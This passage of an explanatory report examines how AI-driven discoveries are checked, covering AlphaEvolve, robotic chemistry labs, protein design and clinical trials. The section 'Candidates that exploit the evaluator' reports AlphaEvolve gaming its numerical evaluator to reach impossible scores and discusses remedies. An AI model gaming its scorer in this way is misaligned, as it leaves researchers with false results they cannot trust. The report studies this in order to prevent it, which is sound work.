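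In another case, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a better one of a certain size existed. It then immediately found constructions close to that size and eventually matched it. But nobody can give this hint for an open problem. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to find, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

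**Engineering results.** A machine in Google's huge computing clusters can run out of memory while its processors are still partly idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the available machines for each new job. The researchers scored it in a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen, and then used it across the whole company. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's prediction. Those measurements matter because the result has no certificate, but they cover only Google's workloads, and outsiders can't rerun them.

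AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix operation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

Several groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 test problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists many more, including PACEvolve, AdaptEvolve and CausalEvolve, all from the first three months of 2026. Some newer systems also train the language model on the problem while they search.

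*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to search for grids of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible and no forbidden block of 1s. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to programs that compute on encrypted data. New systems are hard to compare on old problems because, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out, any model trained after the FunSearch paper may have seen the record-breaking program.

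### A better construction may not be the best one

An arrangement of 604 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 604. Proving that 605 is impossible would require ruling out every arrangement of 605 spheres, which no list of examples can do. Georgiev and colleagues list 868 as the best proven upper limit. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026).

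When a search stops improving, that is only weak evidence that it has found the best answer. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, where the score can't exceed 1, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians independently reached 0.901564 with a different method. The researchers then ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and it reached 0.961, so the first result had not been close to the limit.

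*Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) shows that the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets obtained by combining copies of any single cap set can always be improved. Searching for better cap sets to combine in this way therefore can't find the exact growth rate. The upper limit on the rate is about 2.755, far above the lower bound of 2.2203.

### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

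The loop keeps the highest-scoring programs, including any that score well because of a fault in the evaluator, and shows them to the language model as examples to improve on. Suppose a fault makes the evaluator accept one false candidate per 100,000 tested. A person who checks ten results will probably never notice, but a million candidates would include about ten false ones, which may well outscore all the valid ones. A false-positive rate α that is negligible for ordinary candidates can therefore still make a search return false results.

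Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator on the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its area. The evaluator estimated the overlaps numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every attempt eventually ended with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because of errors in the numerical estimate.

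As a simpler example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 101 evenly spaced points. If the curve is zero except for a narrow spike at each of those points, the program would report a large area, although the true area is almost zero.

For the overlap problem, mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, so an impossible score was easy to recognise. On a problem with no proven limit, a score produced by the same fault could be mistaken for a discovery.

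Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The area under a step function is a finite sum, so a program can compute it exactly. The overlap between a step function and a shifted copy of itself changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so its smallest value occurs at one of those shifts. A finite calculation therefore covers every shift and leaves no gaps to exploit. The same restriction worked well on their related problems.

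Faults also appeared in evaluators that tested a condition only at sample points. A function that has to be positive everywhere, for example, can dip below zero between the points. One remedy is to limit how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds L in absolute value and the points are a distance h apart, a height of at least Lh/2 at every point guarantees that the function never goes below zero between them.

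Rounding causes similar trouble in geometry. Two unit spheres touching a central unit sphere don't overlap if the directions to their centres are at least 60° apart, so the cosine of the angle must be at most 0.5. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R¹²* (2026) describes 842 directions in 12 dimensions with a largest cosine of about 0.5009. This puts the closest centres about 1.998 apart, just under the required 2. An evaluator with a 0.1% tolerance on distance would wrongly accept this arrangement as a record. The paper treats it as a near miss and claims only 841.

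The researchers who found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions also worked with rounded numbers. They accepted an arrangement only when the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In the search for matrix methods, Novikov and colleagues eliminated rounding error by rounding every weight to a whole or half number before checking it.

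An evaluator can also be exact but measure the wrong thing. If it scores only a program's speed, a program that does nothing will get the best score. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of Google's code for running AI models by 32%, the evaluator also compared each new version's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

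Writing down everything a good answer needs can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report a few hours of preparation, which is probably typical of problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely.

### Patterns that fit every computed case

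When an AI system searches for a general rule rather than a single object, a perfect score doesn't prove the rule, because the evaluator tests only some cases. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, they scored each one on a selection of primes and then needed a proof for the rest. In three dimensions, a second AI system proved that one construction works, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult to formalise, so the researchers checked it by hand.

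Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give an example of a rule that fits all the data but is wrong. They studied Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a short table of instructions. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the most steps that a machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. For five states, the answer is 47,176,870. For six states, nobody knows whether 1,094 of the machines ever stop.

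One of these machines is called Antihydra. Two numbers, a and b, describe its tape at certain moments. The AI system simulated the machine, and its language model wrote a program to predict the next pair of numbers from the current one:

- If b is even, b = 2k, the next pair is (a + 2, 3k + 2).
- If b is odd, b = 2k + 1, the next pair is (a − 1, 3k + 3).

The machine reaches (0, 4) after 11 steps, and the rule then gives (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. This matches everything in the simulation. But the rule fails when a is 0 and b is odd, because it would make a equal to −1, and a counts symbols on the tape. The machine stops in that case.

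Since a rises by 2 when b is even and falls by only 1 when b is odd, it tends to grow if the two cases come up about equally often. Antihydra may therefore run for billions of steps without reaching the missing case, which is the only one in which it stops. Nobody knows whether it ever reaches that case. A longer simulation would add evidence for the faulty rule without revealing the fault.

To address this, the researchers let the language model start the machine from any tape it chose, so it could try a = 0 and b = 9 and see the machine stop. They also required a Lean proof that each rule holds for all values and that every pair a rule produces either stops the machine or is covered by another rule. The rule with the missing case fails this requirement because (0, 9) has no valid next pair.

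The system found 52 promising machines, each with at least two rules that correctly predicted every recorded step. It ended with Lean proofs for 26 of them, including 11 with no previously published analysis. Some of the rules for the other 26 machines may also be true, but matching the simulated data perfectly doesn't prove them. The proven rules reduce the question of whether the machines stop to a problem about whole numbers, which may be very difficult to solve.

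### What a field needs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch needs a fast check, a graded score, and a program in which people can isolate the part that the AI should change. The first two are also among Wei's conditions for easy checking. AlphaEvolve can wait hours for a score and rewrite whole files, but it still needs a graded score.

Proving a theorem usually fails that condition, because Lean can reject a proof but doesn't measure how close it was to being right. A puzzle with many separate requirements is easier to score, because an evaluator can count how many a candidate satisfies. People can sometimes design a better score. In a problem about fitting cylinders together so that they all touch, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touched, and got better results faster. The distance score improves as the cylinders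 move closer, before any new pair touches. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects unsolved problems whose answers a program can check without a formal proof, which may show how many more problems of this kind mathematics has.

The score must also come from a computer, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. Mathematics and algorithms qualify because a candidate contains everything the evaluator needs. Parts of engineering qualify because engineers can measure a program's speed directly or use a simulator that they can compare with the real system, as Google did with its scheduling formula.

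In most other sciences, each score would require an experiment. AlphaEvolve tries thousands of candidates on a typical problem. If each one needed a $1,000 laboratory test, 5,000 candidates would cost $5 million, and the search would have to wait for results between rounds. A chemist could score molecules with a computer simulation for much less, but the search would then favour molecules that score well because of the simulation's errors, and only a laboratory test would reveal those errors.

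## Chemistry, materials and molecular biology checked in the laboratory

No program can confirm that a predicted crystal exists or that a new protein sticks to its target. Somebody has to make the substance and measure it. Chemists therefore start with quick checks on a computer and take only the best candidates into the laboratory. For a new crystal, such as a battery material, the checks are:

| Check | Time per candidate | Main cost | What it can get wrong |
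|---|---|---|---|
| A learned model estimates the crystal's energy | Seconds | Computing | Repeats errors in the simulations it learned from |
| A quantum-chemistry simulation calculates the energy | Minutes to days | Computing | Leaves out heat and atoms that mix at random |
| Synthesis | Hours to weeks | Furnace time, ingredients, labour | Fails with a bad recipe even if the compound can exist |
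| X-ray measurement of the product | Minutes, plus analysis | An expert's time | Confuses compounds with similar patterns |
| A second laboratory | Months to years | Another team's work | Shares any flaw in data it reuses |

### Predicting which crystals exist

The usual simulation method is density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the behaviour of electrons to calculate a crystal's energy. At low temperature, a crystal is stable only if no mixture of other substances containing the same atoms has a lower energy.

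Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB whose energy is 0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom below that of the pure elements. A candidate compound, A₃B, is stable only if its energy is lower than that of a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half of the atoms in that mixture belong to AB, so its energy is 0.25 eV per atom below that of the elements. If DFT puts A₃B at 0.28 eV per atom below the elements, the candidate is stable by 0.03 eV, or 30 meV, per atom. If DFT puts it at 0.22 eV below, A₃B should break up into A and AB. Materials scientists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy substances and mixtures the convex hull.

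DFT errors can be larger than that margin. Calculations place LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, so it should decompose, but chemists have made it many times. Such an error also makes rival compounds look more stable than they are.

In 2023 Google DeepMind used GNoME, a model trained on DFT results, to propose 2.2 million crystals predicted to be more stable than any competing mixture of materials then known. About 381,000 were still predicted to be stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful at the same time, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

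### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make some of the crystals that databases predicted. It worked as follows:

1. Language models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, and a furnace heated them for four hours.
3. Another robot ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.
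4. A neural network identified the compounds in the scan, and a second program refined the result.
5. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm looked for a better recipe.

The first version of the A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets after 17 days. In the published version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) claim 36 compounds from 57 targets. At that pace, the A-Lab would need more than 300 years to try every stable crystal that GNoME predicted.

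Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, so a failed synthesis is weak evidence that a compound can't exist. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets the robot never made. Two of those formed once people reground the powder and heated it to a higher temperature.

### What the X-rays showed

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Most of their objections concern disorder. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own sites, but in a disordered one two elements share the same sites at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. DFT can't easily handle a site that is part nickel and part magnesium, so the databases contain only ordered structures.

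One of the claimed compounds was Mg₃NiO₄, which the team made after people stepped in to redo the heating. The database predicted an ordered crystal. X-rays can show whether this is right because they reflect off layers of atoms, and the reflections reinforce each other at an angle θ where

2d sin θ = λ

Here d, the distance over which the layers repeat, is 4.203 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), and λ, the X-ray wavelength, is usually 1.541 Å. This gives sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so an ordered crystal should produce a peak at 2θ = 21.1°.

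A second set of layers lies halfway between the layers of the first, and its reflections are exactly out of step with theirs. In the ordered crystal, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that have no nickel, so the reflections cancel only partly and leave a small peak. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average mixture, so the reflections cancel completely and there is no peak. The A-Lab's scan has no peak at 21.1°.

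The size of the repeating unit also helps to identify the product. It shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in nickel oxide. A size of 4.203 Å corresponds to about (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The A-Lab had apparently made the right mixture of atoms in the wrong arrangement, a disordered blend of the two oxides that chemists have studied for many years.

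Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of fault in the 36 compounds that the paper had classed as full successes. Some compounds have more than one:

| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, although a disordered version is known | 24 |
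| Another group had already reported the compound | 3 |

Five of the 24 are closely related to Naples yellow, a lead-antimony pigment. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. Order would be very hard to see in the tin version, because tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and so scatter X-rays almost equally. In another compound, made of magnesium, copper, vanadium and oxygen, the peak that would reveal order is at 9.3°, below the 10° at which the A-Lab's scans started.

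The refinement program adjusted the target's structure until the calculated pattern matched the data as closely as possible. But a good match doesn't prove that the target is present if a known compound matches just as well. A missing small peak can also rule out the whole structure while hardly changing the overall score. The researchers made some of the errors themselves. When the automatic fit was poor, they substituted disordered versions of the target and still counted a match as a success.

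Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data for their re-analysis from published graphs, and they don't claim that their alternative fits are definitive.

### The correction

In *Author Correction*, published in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab's team wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the system's training data, and re-analysed the scans of the other 40 by hand. Independent reviewers assessed the results. The re-analysis confirmed 36 compounds, but X-rays alone were inconclusive for the other four.

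The two sides defined success differently. The A-Lab's team counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, and by that standard 90% of the reported successes hold up. Leeman and colleagues require a compound that nobody has reported before, and by that standard none do. In the correction, the team therefore gives up the claim that the compounds were new but defends the claim that the robot usually made roughly what it set out to make.

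The correction relies on the same scans as the original paper, so it doesn't answer the objection that X-rays can't distinguish some compounds. A second kind of measurement could settle more of these cases. Neutrons, for example, interact with atomic nuclei, so they can often distinguish elements that scatter X-rays similarly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends independent tests of this kind for future robotic campaigns.

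### Making 34 predicted compounds by hand

The A-Lab dispute did not settle how many database predictions are right. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested 34 predictions from three large databases. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, and heated some samples for another week at 1,000 °C. They compared each X-ray scan with ordered and disordered structures.

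| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| New compound in a predicted structure | 3 |
| Predicted structure, nearly ordered, at a new composition of a known type | 1 |
| New structure, different from the predicted one, at a known composition | 1 |
| Compound that somebody had already reported | 3 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| Mixture of several substances | 11 |
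| Structure unclear | 4 |

Only 8 of the 34 targets formed an ordered crystal at the intended composition, even counting those already known. Three of the ten disordered results are uncertain, two of them because iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that an ordered arrangement would look the same as a disordered one.

The databases also disagreed with each other. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. For two compounds, two databases differed by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one of the databases must be wrong.

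Di Gianluca and colleagues found that two machine-learning models could have avoided most of the failures. One estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. None of the 14 targets that it rated above 50% formed as predicted. The other calculates how the atoms vibrate, which shows whether a structure would collapse into a different one. Eight of the 11 targets that had a disorder estimate below 20%, passed the vibration test and lay below the hull in one of the databases formed. None of the other 23 targets did.

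Without the filters, it took about four syntheses to make one of these compounds (34/8). With them, it would have taken about 1.4 (11/8). But the researchers chose the filters after seeing the results, so a perfect separation is weaker evidence that they work. The researchers need to test the same filters on new targets.

Success rates also vary so much between tests that an average for "AI-predicted materials" would mean little. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family, and another that tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. In a third test, seven of 16 targets formed, but six of the seven were apparently already known.

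Sometimes researchers can't measure the product of an experiment. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), 8 of 24 samples stuck so firmly to their containers that the researchers couldn't analyse them.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

The A-Lab now runs far more experiments, but people still check its conclusions. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used it to heat every pair of 46 common powders. Of the 1,035 experiments, 1,000 produced a powder that they could analyse. The A-Lab's newer software, *Dara* (2025), considers several explanations for each X-ray pattern, which addresses one of the main criticisms of the original system, but people still reviewed the results in two steps.

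The experiment tested Tammann's rule, which chemists use to choose furnace temperatures. According to the rule, a mixture starts to react at two-thirds of the melting point of whichever ingredient melts first. Only 25% of the pairs reacted at that temperature. A simple model trained on these results and published syntheses cut the average error in predicting the starting temperature from 131 °C to 88 °C. Better predictions should mean fewer experiments that fail only because the temperature was wrong, although an error of 88 °C is still large.

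Other robots work faster when the product only has to score well on one measurement. PoLARIS, a system built by researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026). It mixes chemicals in tiny flowing droplets, measures the light each product gives off and uses the result to choose the next recipe. Because brightness is a graded score, the robot can run the same kind of search loop as FunSearch with real chemicals, without having to prove that the material is new.

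Bulk metals take longer to check. ACN Newswire's *Automated platform accelerates research on metallic materials* (2026) describes a Japanese system that handles, X-rays and mechanically tests a metal specimen in about 13 minutes, not counting the heat treatment. Its measurements agreed with manual ones, but an AI doesn't yet choose its heat treatments. Rock-Torcivia's *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (2026) reports that Radical AI, a New York company, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day. Its chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, also led the A-Lab project.

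Scientists who build automated laboratories say the technology is at an early stage. In AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material*, Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory compares these systems to the first computers he worked with there. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that AutoLabs, an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks the instructions for mistakes, but still needs an expert to be involved. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. They also can't speed up a chemical reaction or make cells grow faster.

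### Protein structures and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. Measuring the shape can take months or years, but molecular biologists have found a way to check prediction programs with little extra work. Since 1994 they have held a contest every two years called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that have just measured a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the protein's amino acid sequence and keep the shape secret. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the measurements.

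To calculate GDT, CASP's main score, a program lays the predicted protein shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4, or about 84. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, had a median score of 92.4. Predictions that score above about 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

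Scoring a program's answer against a measured structure takes seconds because other people have already done the expensive work of measuring it for their own purposes. The structures are unpublished, so a program can't have memorised them.

Something similar has happened by accident in crystal prediction. DeepMind trained GNoME on a 2021 copy of the main database of known crystals, and other laboratories reported three of the A-Lab's target compounds between 2021 and 2023. Leeman and colleagues accept these reports as evidence for the predictions, but do not count the compounds as discoveries by the A-Lab.

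CASP tests a program on perhaps a hundred proteins. For other proteins, biologists depend on AlphaFold's own confidence estimates for each part of a structure. CASP can check whether these estimates are reliable, but only for the kinds of protein whose structures laboratories can measure. Proteins without a fixed shape, for example, can't be scored this way.

### Designed proteins

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. AI programs can design thousands of them, and AlphaFold or a similar program then predicts whether each design will fold and attach as intended. This check requires only computing time, but it has the same weaknesses as the model it relies on, so laboratories test the best designs.

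To test AI-designed binders, which are proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, researchers order DNA that encodes each design and use bacteria or cell extracts to make the protein. In one common test, they coat the tip of a glass fibre with the target and dip it into a solution of the binder. Binders that attach thicken the coating and change how it reflects light. The process takes days to weeks, and a laboratory can test many designs side by side.

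If a solution contains binder at concentration c, the fraction of target molecules with a binder attached is

c / (c + K)

where K, the dissociation constant, is smaller for stronger binders. A binder with K = 10 nanomolar occupies half of the targets at a concentration of 10 nanomolar and 90% of them at 90 nanomolar. Researchers measure several concentrations to estimate K. They also try the binder on an unrelated protein, because some proteins stick to almost anything and would otherwise look like hits.

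With older design methods, usually fewer than one in a hundred designed binders worked. RFdiffusion, an AI design program published in 2023, had a hit rate of 19%, and the reported rates for BindCraft, published in 2025, were 10% to 100% depending on the target. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the targets and the definitions of a hit differ. A higher hit rate reduces the number of tests a laboratory needs. With a hit rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one binder among 20 designs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. At 19%, it is 1 − 0.81²⁰, or 98.5%.

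Binders are cheaper to check than crystals for three reasons. The goal is clear, because the protein either attaches to the target or doesn't. The laboratory makes every design in the same way by changing the DNA, whereas each crystal may need its own ingredients and temperature. And one standard measurement works for all the designs. However, a protein that attaches to the target can still do so in the wrong place or have no useful effect, and only clinical trials can show whether it works as a drug.

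### Checking a written report

AI systems also write reports that combine data analysis with findings from published papers, and statements from these two sources need different checks. Edison Scientific's Kosmos, released in 2025, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours and links the statements in its report to code or to a paper. In the company's own study, independent scientists checked 102 statements and judged 79.4% accurate.

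| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine several findings | 57.9% |

A scientist can check a statement from data analysis by repeating the analysis, and a statement from the literature by reading the paper. Interpretations, on which Kosmos did worst, are the hardest to check because they need an expert's judgment and sometimes a new experiment. Interpretations made up only about a fifth of the sample, so their 57.9% accuracy is a rough estimate.

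If a conclusion depends on one statement of each kind and errors occur independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in machine learning, where agents ran the experiments competently but drew conclusions that the results didn't support.

### Hypotheses from an AI co-scientist

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that generates and ranks hypotheses. Two days later it returned five hypotheses. The top one matched his team's finding that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés confirmed with Google that it had not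 had access to his computer.

Penadés could check the hypothesis at once because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A laboratory with the same five hypotheses but no data would have had to run experiments, starting at the top of the list. Google DeepMind reports that Penadés thought the idea would have saved his team years. It might have, because a good first guess avoids dead ends, but the team would still have needed to confirm the hypothesis. This is also a single success that the system's maker chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often the system's top hypothesis is right.

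In a second case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring process that can lead to cirrhosis. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In new tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells to regenerate.

Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. If exactly two of the five work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time by chance. More cell tests could settle that question fairly cheaply, but they couldn't show that either drug helps people with liver disease, in which scarring develops over years.

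## Medicine and the clinical trial

A drug that works on cells in a laboratory may fail in patients because the body breaks it down before it reaches the diseased organ, or because it damages another organ. Doctors therefore give the drug to some patients but not others and compare the results. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo (a dummy treatment) or the usual care, so apart from the drug, the groups differ only by luck.

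Trials run in phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs in the United States:

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
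| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase suggests that 6% to 7% of those that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the share that regulators approve at about 12% and the industry's spending on human trials at about $140 billion a year.

### How many patients a trial needs

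Suppose 10% of patients with a heart condition die within a year on the usual treatment, and a new drug would cut this to 8%. Even if the drug did nothing, one group in a trial would probably have fewer deaths than the other by chance. The trial has to be large enough to distinguish the drug's effect from such chance differences.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the true death rates without and with the drug, D the difference between them, and n the number of patients in each group, or arm. The number needed follows in four steps:

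1. The observed difference varies from one trial to the next. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is E = √([r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / n).
2. At the 5% significance level, researchers accept a difference only if it is larger than 1.96E, because luck alone produces a larger one, in either direction, just 5% of the time.
3. If the true difference is D, the observed one is above D − 0.84E in 80% of trials. For 80% power, this value must equal the threshold, so D − 0.84E = 1.96E, or D = 2.80E.
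4. Substituting the formula for E and solving for n gives n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / D².

Detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 patients per arm (n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02²). On average, 320 patients would die in the control arm and 256 in the treatment arm.

| Death rate without the drug | Death rate with it | Patients per arm | Deaths in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
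| 10% | 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 | 230 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 | 580 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 630 |

Halving the effect from two percentage points to one roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The drug in the last row prevents a fifth of deaths, as in the 10%-to-8% trial, but in healthier people. Its trial needs eleven times as many patients but about the same number of deaths, so researchers often plan a trial around the number of deaths, heart attacks or other events they need to see. They can reach that number by enrolling more patients or by following fewer patients for longer.

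The formula for a trial's size does not depend on how anyone found the drug. If an AI system designs a drug in a day and a chemist takes ten years to design an equally good one, both drugs need a trial of the same size. AI can shrink the trial only by finding drugs with larger effects.

Researchers still need to look for side effects when a drug has a large benefit. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one such case. With 3,000 people, the chance is 95%.

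### Recruitment and the pace of disease

Enrolling patients can take longer than treating them. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an asthma antibody called GB-0895 and is testing it in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the first patient received a dose in January 2026, but the company doesn't expect to finish enrolling until the first half of 2028.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes several limits on recruitment for clinical trials. Volunteers are scarce, and some communities distrust researchers or live far from a trial site. Ethical rules also allow doctors to randomise patients only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better.

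Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI could make recruitment harder by designing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Suppose 10,000 people with a disease are willing to join trials, and AI divides them into five groups of 2,000 that each need a different drug. No group would be large enough for a trial that needs 6,400 patients. But a drug that suits its patients better may also work better, and detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes only 860 patients in total. Treatments for small groups are practical to test only if they bring a large gain.

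Some diseases also progress slowly. Acumen Pharmaceuticals' Alzheimer's drug sabirnetug showed no meaningful benefit over placebo after 18 months in a phase 2 trial, according to BioSpace's *Acumen scraps sole asset after Alzheimer’s fail, plunging stock 80%*. Enrolling more patients couldn't have produced this result in a week, because neither group would have declined enough to compare.

### Surrogate endpoints

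A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour size instead of survival. It makes trials shorter because researchers don't have to wait for deaths or strokes, and smaller because every patient contributes a measurement.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this idea in 1987 in patients who had recently had a heart attack.

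In one part of CAST, 1,498 patients received flecainide, encainide or a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found that more patients were dying on them than on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the researchers stopped both drugs and tested a third, ethmozine, in a second trial. They ended that trial in 1992, again because of higher mortality.

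A small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can conceal this kind of harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died by week six, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients whose heart rhythms the researchers could still record, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias and noted that they hadn't designed the study to measure survival.

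That comparison left out patients who died. Counting deaths as bad outcomes along with arrhythmias gives 11 of 33 patients on the drug and 14 of 35 on placebo, so most of the apparent benefit disappears. McCredie and Scales (2016), in *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*, describe the same problem with cardiac arrest patients, many of whom die before leaving hospital.

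A clinical trial, like a software test, checks only the cases it includes. CAST showed that these drugs were dangerous for the kind of patient it enrolled. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines then extended the warning too far, to other heart conditions and to a related drug that CAST hadn't tested. Few of CAST's patients had received treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries, which is more common today.

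Blood pressure has proved a much more reliable surrogate. Trials have found that several classes of drugs that lower it in different ways also reduce strokes. This variety is important because a harmful side effect of one class is unlikely to occur in all the others.

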